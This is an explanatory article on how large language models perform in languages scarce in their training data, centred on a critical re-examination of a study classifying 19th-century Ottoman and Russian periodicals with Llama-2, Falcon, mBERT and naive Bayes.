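# Large language models and the languages missing from their training data

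## What coverage, zero-shot use and a bag-of-words baseline are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it processes an enormous corpus, mostly from the web, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the network) to get better at predicting the next piece of text. How well the model later handles a language depends heavily on how much of that language the corpus contained, and the web has far more text in some languages than in others. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed almost 100 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that about 40% of the documents were in English. The other 60% covered all other languages combined, and the world has more than 7,000 languages.

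Models therefore do much better in English or Chinese than in most other languages. On some tasks in poorly covered languages, a classifier that only counts words has beaten networks with billions of weights.

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. A component called the tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has around 250,000 entries in Google's Gemma models. A common English word is usually one token, while a word from a language that was rare in the text used to build the vocabulary tends to be split into several.

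### How a language can be poorly covered

Coverage is how much text in a language the pretraining data contains, in which script and of what kind. A language with no measurable text in a model's pretraining data is an unseen language for that model. *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) mentions Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and no presence on the internet.

Far more often there is some text, but very little. The corpus that Penedo and colleagues built has about 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of those reach 10,000 documents, and 642 have a hundred or fewer. Even these counts can be too high, because the software that sorts web pages by language easily mistakes pages in a big language for a related small one. Penedo and colleagues report that such errors sometimes account for more than 90% of the pages assigned to a small language,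 and they had to build special word lists to remove them.

Script is a separate problem, because a model works on strings of characters. FineWeb2 lists Standard Arabic in Arabic letters and Standard Arabic in Latin letters separately. Training on millions of pages in one script gives a model little direct help with the other, since the two versions of a sentence share almost no tokens.

The text available in a language may also lack variety. In 70% of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Because the Bible is often the only text that languages have in common, Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Taxi1500*, used it to build a classification test for more than 1,500 languages. Annotators labeled English verses by topic, and the labels were carried over to the same verses in the other languages.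 The test uses only the New Testament, because many low-resource languages have no translation of the rest. A model that has learned a language from such verses has seen a lot of religious vocabulary but almost none about subjects like football or tax law.

Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared models on *SIB-200*, a topic-classification test in 205 languages and dialects. Glot-500, which covers 500 languages, did considerably worse overall than XLM-R, which covers 100. They concluded that adding languages without adding kinds of text does not help. Model size does not explain the gap, because even the small version of XLM-R, which has fewer weights than Glot-500, did better. But the two models differ in other ways, so the kind of text may not account for the whole difference.

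### Unseen, low-resource and historical languages

A language is "unseen" only in relation to a particular model. XLM-R's pretraining covered 90 of the 205 languages in SIB-200 and Glot-500's covered 177, so dozens of languages are unseen for XLM-R but not for Glot-500. *Opportunities and Challenges of Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-5 supports Manchu but NLLB, Meta's translation model, does not, and that NLLB supports Istro-Venetian, on which GPT-5 is inaccurate.

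A language is "low-resource" if it has little digital text or little labelled data, however many people speak it. Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, is low-resource even though it has more than ten million speakers and is written in a Latin alphabet. Whether it is also unseen depends on the model's training data.

A historical language is an earlier written form that has gone out of everyday use. The main example here is Ottoman Turkish, the official language of the Ottoman Empire. It was based on Anatolian Turkish, borrowed heavily from Arabic and Persian (including some Persian grammar), and used the Arabo-Persian script without a standard spelling. In 1928 the Turkish Republic switched to Latin letters, and a state committee then began replacing Arabic and Persian words with newly coined Turkish ones. According to Tekgürler, native speakers of Turkish can no longer readily understand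 Ottoman even in Latin transliteration, and software for modern Turkish cannot be applied to it directly. A model's training data may well include the letters in Arabic and Persian text and much of the grammar in modern Turkish, but it rarely includes the two together.

Ottoman Turkish is a low-resource historical language, but it is hard to say whether it is strictly unseen, because some material is online. Tekgürler points out that training corpora may include several translations of the 18th-century memoir used in *LLMs for Translation*, as well as a Latin transliteration published in 2020.

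Russian has far better coverage than Ottoman. In *A multi-level multi-label text classification dataset of 19th century Ottoman and Russian*, Gokceoglu, Cavusoglu and colleagues (2024) note that nobody considers Russian low-resource, although computational work on its nineteenth-century texts remains limited. An old Russian article is therefore an unusual text in a well-covered language, which is a much milder problem than poor coverage of the language itself.

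### Ways of putting a model to a task

Suppose a historian wants a model to sort articles from old periodicals by topic. The simplest option is zero-shot prompting, in which the historian gives the model an article and a list of topics and asks which topic fits. The historian supplies no labelled examples and the model's weights don't change, so the result depends on what the model learned about the language in pretraining. Adelani and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way, with the question in English and the sentence to classify in each of the 205 languages.

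The historian can also put a few labelled articles in the prompt before the new one, which is called in-context learning or few-shot prompting. The weights still do not change, and the examples help only while they are in the prompt.

Cross-lingual transfer uses labelled data in a different language from the one being tested. Adelani and colleagues trained XLM-R on labelled sentences in English, French, Arabic or Chinese, then tested it on the other languages. This can work only if pretraining has already linked the two languages inside the model. Researchers often call this "zero-shot" too, because the model gets no labelled text in the test language. Unlike a prompted model, however, it has been trained on hundreds of labelled examples of the task (701 sentences in SIB-200).

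With labelled articles in the right language, the historian can fine-tune, meaning continue the training on those examples. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, and for a model with seven billion weights that takes a lot of memory. Two shortcuts are common:

- **LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights. Beside each large matrix of weights that it modifies, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the large one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 between them.
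- **A linear probe** freezes the whole model and trains only a final layer, which turns the model's internal summary of a text into a label. In multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older and much smaller model from Google, that summary is 768 numbers long. A probe with three labels therefore has 2,307 numbers to learn, against roughly 110 million in the model. If the frozen part represents Ottoman badly, the last layer has little to work with.

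Quantisation also saves memory, by storing each weight less precisely, which introduces rounding error. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. At 4 bits, which allow only sixteen different values, they take 3.5 gigabytes plus some overhead. Gokceoglu and colleagues combined 4-bit weights with LoRA to train two seven-billion-weight models on graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory, and used a linear probe for mBERT. A poor score from a large model trained this way can reflect the quantisation and LoRA as well as the coverage.

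### Counting words

A bag of words records which words a text contains, and sometimes how often, and throws away their order. Naive Bayes is a classifier that works on such bags. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, date it to 1961, when its inventor wanted to sort documents by subject. For a text with the words w₁ to wₙ, it gives every class c a score and picks the class with the highest:

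score(c) = P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × … × P(wₙ | c)

P(c) is the share of training texts that belong to class c. P(w | c) is the probability of finding word w in a text of that class. The method is called "naive" because it multiplies these probabilities as if words occurred independently of one another within a class. This assumption is false, but the method often picks the right class anyway.

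The obvious estimate of P(w | c) is the number of times w occurs in the class, divided by the number of words in the class. This breaks as soon as a word is missing from a class, because one zero wipes out the whole product. The textbook page *Naive Bayes text classification* has the example of a sentence about Britain being a member of the WTO: if "WTO" only ever occurred in the training texts about China, the class "UK" gets a probability of zero, however often the sentence mentions Britain. Add-one smoothing fixes this by pretending that every word occurred once more in each class than it did:

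P(w | c) = (count of w in c + 1) / (number of words in c + V)

V is the number of different words in all the training texts. The classifier skips any word in a new text that never occurred in training.

Here are four invented training texts, in a language most readers will not know:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| gül bülbül gül | poem |
| aşk gül | poem |
| devlet kanun | article |
| millet kanun devlet | article |

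The new text is "gül aşk millet deniz". Half of the training texts are poems, so P(poem) and P(article) are both 1/2. Each class has five words in all, and the training texts contain six different words, so the denominator of every word probability is 5 + 6 = 11. Each numerator is the word's count plus one. The word "deniz" never occurred in training and is ignored. In the poems, "gül" occurs three times, "aşk" once and "millet" never, which gives 4/11, 2/11 and 1/11. In the articles, "gül" and "aşk" never occur and "millet" occurs once, which gives 1/11, 1/11 and 2/11.

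score(poem) = 1/2 × 4/11 × 2/11 × 1/11 = 4/1331

score(article) = 1/2 × 1/11 × 1/11 × 2/11 = 1/1331

The poem wins by four to one. Without smoothing both scores would have been zero.

The words are Turkish, and Ottoman writers used them too: rose, nightingale and love in the poems, and state, law and nation in the articles. Naive Bayes doesn't use their meanings, and it would give the same answer if each word were replaced by its own code number. It needs labelled texts and a way of telling where words begin and end, but no prior knowledge of the language. Zero-shot prompting uses no labels and relies entirely on what the model learned beforehand. A fine-tuned model has both labels and pretraining, so when it does worse than naive Bayes on the same labels, either its pretraining contributed very little that was useful for the task, or the fine-tuning failed to use what the model had learned.

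A bag of words ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same bag. It also counts two spellings of one Ottoman word as two unrelated words. These problems matter less in long texts, which offer many clues, and in practice the vocabularies are large. Gokceoglu and colleagues used between 55,507 and 179,873 different words for their Ottoman tasks, and recorded only whether each word was present. Jurafsky and Martin note that for many classification tasks, whether a word occurs matters more than how often.

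### Scores and the baseline they have to beat

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. It is misleading when one label dominates. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that are about its pies. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, and any real classifier should beat it. In SIB-200, the most common topic accounts for 51 of the 204 test sentences, so the baseline is 25%, well above the 14% expected from guessing randomly among the seven topics.

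In a test set of eight articles and two poems, always answering "article" is right 80% of the time. Suppose a classifier instead estimates the probability that each text is a poem, and labels it a poem if that probability is at least 0.5. If it gives one poem 0.9, one article 0.6, the other poem 0.4 and the remaining seven articles less than 0.4, it mislabels one article and one poem, so its accuracy is also 80%.

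F1 distinguishes the classifier from the program that always answers "article". For each class, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of texts given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of texts in the class that were given the label. The classifier labeled two texts as poems and was right about one, and it found one of the two real poems. Its precision and recall for poems are both 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5. Its F1 for articles is 0.875. The other program gets 0 for poems and 0.89 for articles.

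Average precision depends on the ranking of the texts, not on the 0.5 cut-off. When the texts are ranked from most to least likely to be a poem, the real poems are in first and third place. At first place, one text out of one is a poem, and at third place, two out of three are. The average of 1 and 2/3 is 0.83, and the same procedure for articles gives 0.99. The *average_precision_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses this calculation. Mean average precision (mAP) averages these scores over the classes. The macro version weights all classes equally, and the weighted version weights each class by its number of texts.

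| | Always "article" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Macro mAP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Weighted mAP | 0.68 | 0.96 |

A program that gives every text the same score gets an average precision for each class equal to that class's share of the texts, which is 0.8 for articles and 0.2 for poems. Weighting these by class size gives a weighted mAP of 0.68. If one class is very large, a weighted mAP that looks good may be close to the score of a program that has learned nothing.

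Some tasks allow several labels per text, so an essay could be labelled both politics and literature. The model decides on each label separately, usually assigning it if its probability is at least 0.5. If every probability is below that threshold, the model assigns no labels and its F1 is zero, even if its ranking is decent. Gokceoglu and colleagues judged their models mainly by weighted mAP, which they could compute for both single-label and multi-label tasks.

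## Ottoman and Russian periodicals: Llama-2 and Falcon against word counts

Gokceoglu and colleagues wanted to help historians sort digitised periodicals by machine. They collected 1,819 Ottoman Turkish and 1,058 Russian articles from the 1830s to the 1910s, had experts on the period label them, and trained four classifiers as baselines for later research. Two were large language models from 2023, Llama-2 from Meta and Falcon from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Naive Bayes scored best on eight of the nine Ottoman tasks, while Llama-2 beat naive Bayes on six of the seven Russian tasks.

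One would expect that pattern if large models fail in languages that their pretraining text lacks. But most of the test sets are small, some of the published scores are arithmetically impossible, and on a few Ottoman tasks the large models did no better than a program that ignores the text.

### The articles and their labels

Much of the Ottoman material existed only on paper. The team tried Abbyy and Tesseract for turning page images into text, but found both too inaccurate and settled on Google Lens. Experts then corrected the output against the page images. Nobody measured how many errors remained. Leftover errors would affect both methods, because a misread letter gives naive Bayes a new word and a language model an odd string of tokens.

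The Ottoman articles come from 685 journals and average about 1,005 words, while the Russian articles come from 198 journals and average about 4,631 words.

The labels form a tree with four levels, of which the experiments use the first three. At the first level, the Ottoman set has 481 literary texts, 929 pieces of "cultural discourse" (mostly critical articles, but also reviews, letters and biographies) and 409 others, such as news items, advertisements and obituaries. At the second level, literary texts have a type, such as poem or novel, while cultural discourse has both a type and a subject. The third level divides the subjects, so that philosophy splits into areas such as political philosophy, ethics and aesthetics. A text has one label at the first level and one literary type, but all the other tasks allow several labels.

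One expert labelled each text, a second reviewed the labels, and a team leader made the final decision. Gokceoglu and colleagues did not calculate how often two experts would independently choose the same label. They argue that labelling requires expertise and is not inherently subjective, but concede that experts might disagree about literary movements, which overlap. The best weighted mAP on the Ottoman movement task is 43.09, and without an agreement figure it is hard to know how much higher a perfect classifier could score.

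### The four classifiers

Llama-2-7b and Falcon-7b, with about seven billion weights each, were the smallest models in their families. The team trained both with LoRA on 4-bit weights and used mBERT as a linear probe.

For each task, the researchers dropped classes with fewer than ten texts. They split the remaining articles into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with roughly the same class proportions in each. They used the validation texts to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They ran no experiment with fewer than 15 test texts, which probably explains why Russian has two fewer tasks than Ottoman. Only 32 Russian articles have the subject "identity", which would leave about five for testing.

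The large models took at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The team cut longer articles into consecutive chunks of that length, trained on the chunks, and at test time averaged each label's probability over all the chunks of an article. Suppose an essay fills three chunks and discusses ethics only in the first. If the probabilities for "ethics" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the essay doesn't get the label despite the high probability for the first chunk. mBERT accepts only 512 tokens, so its chunks must have been shorter, but the paper doesn't give their length. Naive Bayes used the whole article at once.

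### The scores

The scores below are weighted mAPs. For comparison, the last column gives the approximate score of a program that rates every text identically, calculated from the published class counts. Three rows have no value there because the number of articles without any label for that task cannot be determined from the counts. Bold marks the best classifier.

| Task | Llama-2 | Falcon | mBERT | Naive Bayes | Same rating for every text |
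|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ottoman** | | | | | |
| First level | **81.54** | 81.08 | 81.00 | 78.75 | 38 |
| Literary text type | 50.23 | 50.23 | 65.39 | **92.50** | 48 |
| Cultural discourse: subject | 52.02 | 51.65 | 53.14 | **64.43** | 42 |
| Cultural discourse: type | 66.09 | 63.73 | 66.44 | **69.29** | 65 |
| Philosophy | 40.61 | 39.90 | 39.54 | **57.54** | 30 |
| Literary movement | 32.04 | 28.68 | 29.14 | **43.09** | – |
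| Literary genre | 65.43 | 56.47 | 55.30 | **69.13** | – |
| Modernisation | 42.83 | 37.86 | 38.42 | **58.68** | 31 |
| Identity | 66.48 | 70.84 | 57.64 | **76.48** | 64 |
| **Russian** | | | | | |
| First level | **87.40** | 80.22 | 84.30 | 75.81 | 36 |
| Literary text type | **88.25** | 76.96 | 73.65 | 85.95 | 56 |
| Cultural discourse: subject | **69.60** | 45.06 | 60.63 | 36.04 | 36 |
| Cultural discourse: type | **67.23** | 48.13 | 59.51 | 49.93 | 40 |
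| Philosophy | **69.94** | 49.42 | 65.29 | 62.62 | 48 |
| Literary genre | 40.07 | 38.77 | 54.15 | **56.51** | – |
| Modernisation | **53.78** | 37.51 | 36.61 | 52.13 | 31 |

Across the nine Ottoman tasks, naive Bayes led Llama-2 by a median of 11 points. Llama-2 did better only at the first level, where all four classifiers were within three points of each other.

Of the two language models, only Llama-2 did well on the Russian tasks. Falcon did worse than naive Bayes on five of the seven and worse than Llama-2 on all seven. Gokceoglu and colleagues think Llama-2 did well because its pretraining data contained some Russian.

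Some of the Ottoman results look less impressive when compared with the last column. About 86% of the cultural-discourse texts are articles, so a program that ignores the text scores about 65 on that task. Llama-2 and mBERT scored about 66 and Falcon slightly under 64, so these three networks had learned almost nothing about the task. Naive Bayes, at 69, had not learned much either. Llama-2 also scored close to such a program on the identity task.

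Naive Bayes also failed in Russian, scoring 36.04 on the subjects of cultural discourse, which is what a program that ignores the text would get. Llama-2's biggest Russian win, by almost 34 points, was therefore against a classifier that was doing nothing useful. Naive Bayes may have scored so low because the Russian articles are long. It multiplies the probabilities of thousands of words, which pushes its estimates to almost exactly 0 or 1, so many articles tie and are ranked poorly.

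### Poems, short stories and novels

The widest gap in the study is on Ottoman literary text types, where naive Bayes scored 92.50 and both large models scored 50.23. Without the classes that were too small (eight plays and four translated texts), the published counts leave 278 poems, 99 short stories and 57 novels. Poems are 64% of those 434 texts, so always answering "poem" would be right about 64% of the time. Llama-2 (53.61%), Falcon (52.94%) and mBERT (55.89%) all had reported accuracies below that baseline, while naive Bayes reached 82.92%.

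The paper defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. If it were instead the average of the accuracies for each class, always answering "poem" would score only 33%, and the large models could still have learned something. One row of the Russian results supports the paper's definition. On Russian text types, mBERT has an accuracy of 7.41%, a macro F1 of 3.45 and a weighted F1 of 1.02. All three figures follow if the test set has 54 texts in four classes and mBERT put every text into a class with only four members. Averaged by class, its accuracy would then be 25%. The Ottoman figures for Falcon and mBERT also fit the paper's definition, since 36 and 38 correct answers out of 68 give 52.94% and 55.88% respectively.

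The weighted mAP points the same way. Llama-2 and Falcon scored 50.23, and a program that rates every text identically would score 48.

The test set was 15% of 434 texts, or about 65. For Llama-2's accuracy of 53.61% on that many texts, the usual 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is 12 points. Its real accuracy on texts like these could therefore be as high as 66%, about the same as always answering "poem". The margin for naive Bayes is nine points. The 29-point gap between the two is far too large to put down to luck, so naive Bayes clearly did better on this task. But the training of both Llama-2 and Falcon had more or less failed, which limits what we can conclude about Ottoman from the size of the gap.

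The same task gave different results in Russian. Poems make up 73% of the literary texts left after the cut, so labeling every text "poem" would be 73% accurate. None of the four classifiers reached that accuracy, with Llama-2 at 68.50% and naive Bayes at 69.19%. Llama-2 still ranked Russian texts by type quite well, with a weighted mAP of 88.25, compared with 56 for a program that ignores the text.

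### Errors and contradictions in the numbers

Some of the published scores can't be right. On the first-level Ottoman task, the accuracy reported for each of Falcon, mBERT and naive Bayes matches its macro mAP to two decimal places (77.93, 78.91 and 79.53). The two metrics are calculated differently, so three exact matches are almost certainly a copying mistake.

Falcon's macro F1 of 82.44 and weighted F1 of 62.65 on the same task cannot both be correct. For a macro F1 of 82.44, the three classes' F1 scores must add up to about 247. Even if the biggest class had the lowest possible score, 47, and the other two scored 100, the weighted F1 would still be 73. Swapping the two numbers would not fix this, because a macro F1 of 62.65 would limit the weighted F1 to about 74, well below 82.44.

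The figures for Ottoman modernisation also contain a smaller error. Falcon's precision of 47.82% and recall of 12.50% give an F1 of about 20, but the printed F1 is zero.

Which model does best often depends on the metric. On the first-level Ottoman task, naive Bayes has the highest accuracy, Llama-2 the highest weighted mAP, mBERT the highest weighted F1 and Falcon the highest macro F1, although that last value is impossible. With about 273 test texts, an accuracy near 78% has a margin of error of five points either way, so this task is best treated as a tie.

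The rankings reverse most strangely on Ottoman identity, where Naive Bayes has the highest weighted mAP (76.48 to Falcon's 70.84) but the lowest F1 (54.54 to Falcon's 74.55). The task has two labels, "localism" and "westernizer", and many articles have both. Giving both labels to every article would produce an F1 of about 76, higher than that of any of the four classifiers. The test set has only about 20 articles, so both rankings are weak evidence of which classifier is better.

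The F1 scores also show that some models did not distinguish between texts. mBERT has an F1 of zero on four of the multi-label tasks, three of them Ottoman, because none of its probabilities reached 0.5. On Russian philosophy, Falcon and mBERT have the same precision, 74.29%, and the same recall, 55.32%. A model would get these scores by assigning 35 labels, 26 of them correct, when there were 47 to find. The test set should have about 35 articles, and 73% of the Russian philosophy articles are about political philosophy, so both models most likely labelled every article "political philosophy" and nothing else.

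The most serious problem is that naive Bayes and the networks do not seem to have been tested on the same texts. On Russian modernisation, the three networks have recalls of 23.81%, 9.52% and 19.04%, or 5, 2 and 4 of 21 labels. That fits the stated design, since 15% of the 145 labels in this task is about 22. Naive Bayes has a recall of 64.51%, which matches 20 of 31 labels but no whole number out of 21. Literary genre in both languages and Ottoman identity have similar mismatches. In each case, the naive Bayes figure fits a test set with a fifth to a quarter of the labels. If the rest went into training, naive Bayes also had slightly more labelled text to train on than the networks, which had 70%.

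This would not overturn a lead of 42 points, or even 15, but it does make leads of three or four points, as on Ottoman literary genre and the types of cultural discourse, too small to count for much. The team has put the data from its project, NONWESTLIT, online, including the test texts for the first Ottoman task (*ottoman_first_level*), so anyone could rerun that comparison on a single set of texts.

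### Why the large models lost

Gokceoglu and colleagues attribute the Ottoman results mainly to poor coverage of the language in the training data. In their conclusion, they describe the problem as one of low-resource languages "not included in their pre-training data". But they did not search the training data for Ottoman, and they list several other possible reasons for the models' poor results.

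The comparison with Russian is the best evidence for their explanation. The team used the same models, 4-bit weights and chunking method for both languages. On all six tasks that exist in both languages and have a known baseline, meaning the score of a program that ignores the text, Llama-2 beat the baseline by more in Russian. Its margin on the subjects of cultural discourse was about 34 points in Russian and about 10 in Ottoman, and on philosophy it was 22 and 10. Russian had fewer labelled articles, and they were over four times as long, so a shortage of labels or the chunking would have hurt Llama-2 more in Russian if either had been the main problem.

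But Llama-2 explains only part of the reversal between the languages. Naive Bayes also scored further above the floor in Ottoman than in Russian on five of the same six tasks. It had almost twice as many Ottoman articles to learn from, and their moderate length suited it.

The study also cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of how Ottoman is written, because it does not test the same language in different scripts. Tokenisers can cut Ottoman's script and irregular spellings into many small pieces, so an article of 1,005 words may fill several chunks. Russian is also written in a different script from English, but its spelling was far more regular than Ottoman's. Later projects often avoid the script problem by starting from Latin transcriptions, as *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) does with 54,670 documents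 from Istanbul courts.

*Towards a Clean Text Corpus for Ottoman Turkish* (2024) offers some independent support for the coverage explanation. It describes continued pretraining of BERTurk, a model for modern Turkish, on a new collection of Ottoman text. Preliminary results suggested that this helped the model find names in Ottoman documents. The result is only suggestive here, because finding names is a different task from sorting articles by subject and BERTurk is much smaller than Llama-2.

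#### Frozen and compressed weights

Gokceoglu and colleagues warn that freezing the original weights and storing them in 4 bits "can substantially hurt the performance of the models". How much it hurt them is an open question. *QLoRA* (2023), which popularised training LoRA matrices on top of 4-bit weights, found that its method matched both 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning on standard academic benchmarks. A simpler 4-bit format, FP4, scored about one percentage point lower. On that evidence, quantisation should lower scores by a few points at most, far less than the 42 points by which Llama-2 trails naive Bayes on literary types. But the benchmarks in *QLoRA* are weak evidence about an unfamiliar language.

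Multilingual tests since then have found larger and less predictable losses. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after quantisation in up to 23 languages. A multilingual model with eight billion weights, about the size of the ones in the Ottoman study, lost an average of 3.0% of its score in languages with Latin script and 3.7% in the others. Its scores on some tasks fell much more, including an 8.5% drop in reading comprehension at 4 bits in languages other than English.

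Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested smaller and newer models and found that the damage from quantization varies by language and model. On difficult multiple-choice questions in Russian, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model (two billion weights) fell from 23.6% to 7.5% when its weights were reduced to 4 bits, while the next size up gained 1.6 points. In Arabic, one of the two Gemma 4 models lost 11.4 points and the other lost 0.7. These results are too uneven to estimate the loss for Llama-2 in Ottoman.

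Both studies quantised finished models and tested them without further training. Gokceoglu and colleagues instead trained the LoRA matrices on top of the 4-bit weights, which gives a model a chance to compensate for rounding errors. Quantisation also can't explain why mBERT did badly, since the paper's warning about 4-bit weights concerns only Llama-2 and Falcon. Yet mBERT scored within three points of both on Ottoman subjects, types and philosophy. The linear probe was a separate handicap. The three networks' similarly poor scores are what one would expect if none of them had a usable representation of the language, but each could also have been trained too little in its own way.

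The training recipe may be to blame. The team's code, copied in ecosyste.ms' *NONWESTLIT Project Codebase* (2023), an index of open-source software, includes the command for a Falcon classifier with three labels. The command attaches LoRA matrices only to the part of the network that computes attention (how much each token draws on the others), passes over the training data seven times, and sets a learning rate of 0.00003, near the bottom of the paper's range of 0.0000175 to 0.0002. The batch size is 2 and the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is 0.1, whereas the paper uses a batch size of 4 and a weight decay of at most 0.01. The command may come from an early run. Still, a low learning rate and a few hundred training texts can easily leave a model almost unchanged, and its scores on Ottoman literary types look very much as if that happened.

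#### Few labels, long texts and telltale words

The training sets were small. After the 70% split, the literary-type task had roughly 195 poems, 69 short stories and 40 novels, and the Ottoman identity task had about 95 articles in total. Naive Bayes works well with so few examples because it only counts words. A seven-billion-weight model has to fit millions of LoRA parameters to the same examples, and it needs a good representation of the language to learn much from them.

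In the Ottoman results of Gokceoglu and colleagues, the gap between naive Bayes and Llama-2 is three points on the types of cultural discourse, with 929 texts, and 16 points on modernisation, with 152. These scores don't support their observation that the gap narrows as the number of samples falls. How hard the labels are to tell apart seems to matter more than how many texts there are.

The team also names chunking as a limitation, because most chunks of a long article may not contain enough to reveal the label of the whole. This should matter most for subjects, which can come up in one passage and not the next, and much less for poems, which are usually short. Yet the large models did worst against word counts on the task with the poems, so chunking cannot be the main reason for that result.

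For that task, Gokceoglu and colleagues suggest that particular words identify the type of text, especially in Ottoman, which is plausible for poems full of roses and nightingales. But Llama-2 and Falcon trained on texts containing the same words, and a model that had learned even a handful of them should have done better than always answering "poem". The words therefore explain why naive Bayes did so well, but not why the other models did so badly. One possible cause is the tokeniser, which may split a rare Ottoman word into fragments that also appear in many other words, so that no single token signals a poem.

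Ablations, experiments that change one component and hold the rest fixed, could distinguish between these explanations. The same Llama-2 could be trained on Ottoman in 16 bits, or on Latin transliterations of the same articles. Cutting the Ottoman set to the size of the Russian one would test whether naive Bayes led because of the extra labels. Limiting naive Bayes to the first 2,048 tokens of each article would test the effect of chunking. Gokceoglu and colleagues ran none of these experiments, so we cannot tell from their scores how much of the result comes from the missing Ottoman text and how much from the way they trained the models.

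## What Llama-2 and Falcon were trained on

Meta kept Llama-2's corpus private but published a breakdown of its documents by language. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released part of Falcon's corpus and described the rest. These sources are enough to check whether either model was trained on anything close to Ottoman, and whether Llama-2 might have done better in Russian because it was trained on more Russian.

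### Llama-2's languages

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists every language that made up more than 0.005% of the pretraining documents. English made up 89.70%. Another 8.38% was labelled "unknown", some of which was programming code. The other 26 languages together made up 1.91%. German had the largest share of these, at 0.17%, and Russian, Chinese and Spanish each had 0.13%.

Turkish, Arabic and Persian are missing from the list, as are all languages written in the Arabic script. For this reason, *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) classes Arabic as an extremely low-resource language for Llama-2. The published shares add up to 99.99%, so even allowing for rounding, all the unlisted languages together probably made up no more than a few hundredths of a percent. Ottoman drew on Turkish, Arabic and Persian, so Llama-2 had very little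 text from which it could have worked out Ottoman.

A language's size on the web does not explain whether it is on Llama-2's list. Slovenian is listed, at 0.01%, but Turkish is not, although it has almost 89 million documents in FineWeb2, or 1.94% of the total, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model. The likely reason is that the first LLaMA's corpus included Wikipedia text in 20 languages, all written in Latin or Cyrillic letters (*Data Mixture Inference*, 2024). Those languages included Russian but not Turkish, Arabic or Persian, and all 20 are on Llama-2's list.

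Meta describes Llama-2's corpus as a new mix, so it may have changed this selection, but the overlap suggests that Meta kept most of it. That would also explain why Swedish, at 0.15%, ranks above Spanish, because a computer program wrote a large part of the Swedish Wikipedia, in very short articles. Much of Llama-2's Russian would then have been encyclopaedia text, which is decent preparation for sorting essays by subject.

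### What the count can miss

Touvron and colleagues ran fastText, a program that guesses the language of a text, on each document. They accepted the program's best guess if it had a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise counted the document as unknown. The unknown group is so large that if a thousandth of it were Turkish, Turkish would have passed the cut-off of 0.005%.

Each document also gets only one label, so an English page that quotes a Persian poem counts as English. A language identifier with no label for Ottoman must label an Ottoman page as something else, most likely Arabic, Persian or unknown. Meta's list therefore doesn't rule out that Llama-2 processed some Ottoman.

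Stray text of this kind does seem to get into the training data, but some evidence suggests it is of little use. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, expected Llama-2 to have seen small amounts of Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which are also missing from Meta's list. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 3,200 sample conversations, at first all in English and then with other languages mixed in. They then gave it 300 requests in each test language and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers for helpfulness.

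For languages on Meta's list, from German down to Slovenian, the grades rose sharply once the conversations included a second language, even if it was not the one tested, and levelled off at three languages. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, the grades stayed low however many languages the conversations covered. A language identifier could recognise the language of these answers, but on inspection most of them were nonsense.

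### Falcon's English web pages

Falcon's main source was RefinedWeb, which consists of Common Crawl pages that TII filtered for quality and duplicates. The English part, which is most of it, contains only pages that a language identifier had classified as English. Kew and colleagues ran a different identifier, also with a threshold of 0.5, on about 320 million documents from the public version. It classified 95.751% of them as English, 3.902% as unknown and 0.006% as Russian.

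At percentages this small, the language identifier's errors can outweigh the real foreign text. The most common labels after English were Malay (0.045%) and Swahili (0.038%), both ahead of French, which is hard to believe for the open web. Most of the pages labeled Malay or Swahili were probably odd English pages. The Russian figure should be more reliable, because software rarely mistakes Latin letters for Cyrillic.

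Kew and colleagues warn that TII mixed RefinedWeb with other corpora, so the real proportions in Falcon may differ. TII has published conflicting accounts of the mix. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives the same percentages for every size of Falcon: 76% English web pages, 8% web pages in other, mainly European languages, 6% books, 5% online conversations, 3% code and 2% technical text. But the *Falcon-7B* model card lists 79% English web pages, 3% French ones and none in any other language. The *Model Card for Falcon-7B-Instruct*, for the chat-tuned version, lists the model's languages as English and French. The cards are probably the better guide to the seven-billion-weight model, since they are specific to it and the *Falcon-7B* card gives a token count for each source.

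RefinedWeb is clearly more English than Llama-2's corpus, but Falcon's whole mix may not be. By TII's count, Falcon-7b processed 45 billion tokens of French, while the 26 non-English languages on Meta's list for Llama-2 total about 38 billion (1.91% of 2 trillion). Falcon's non-English text was concentrated in one language or a few European ones.

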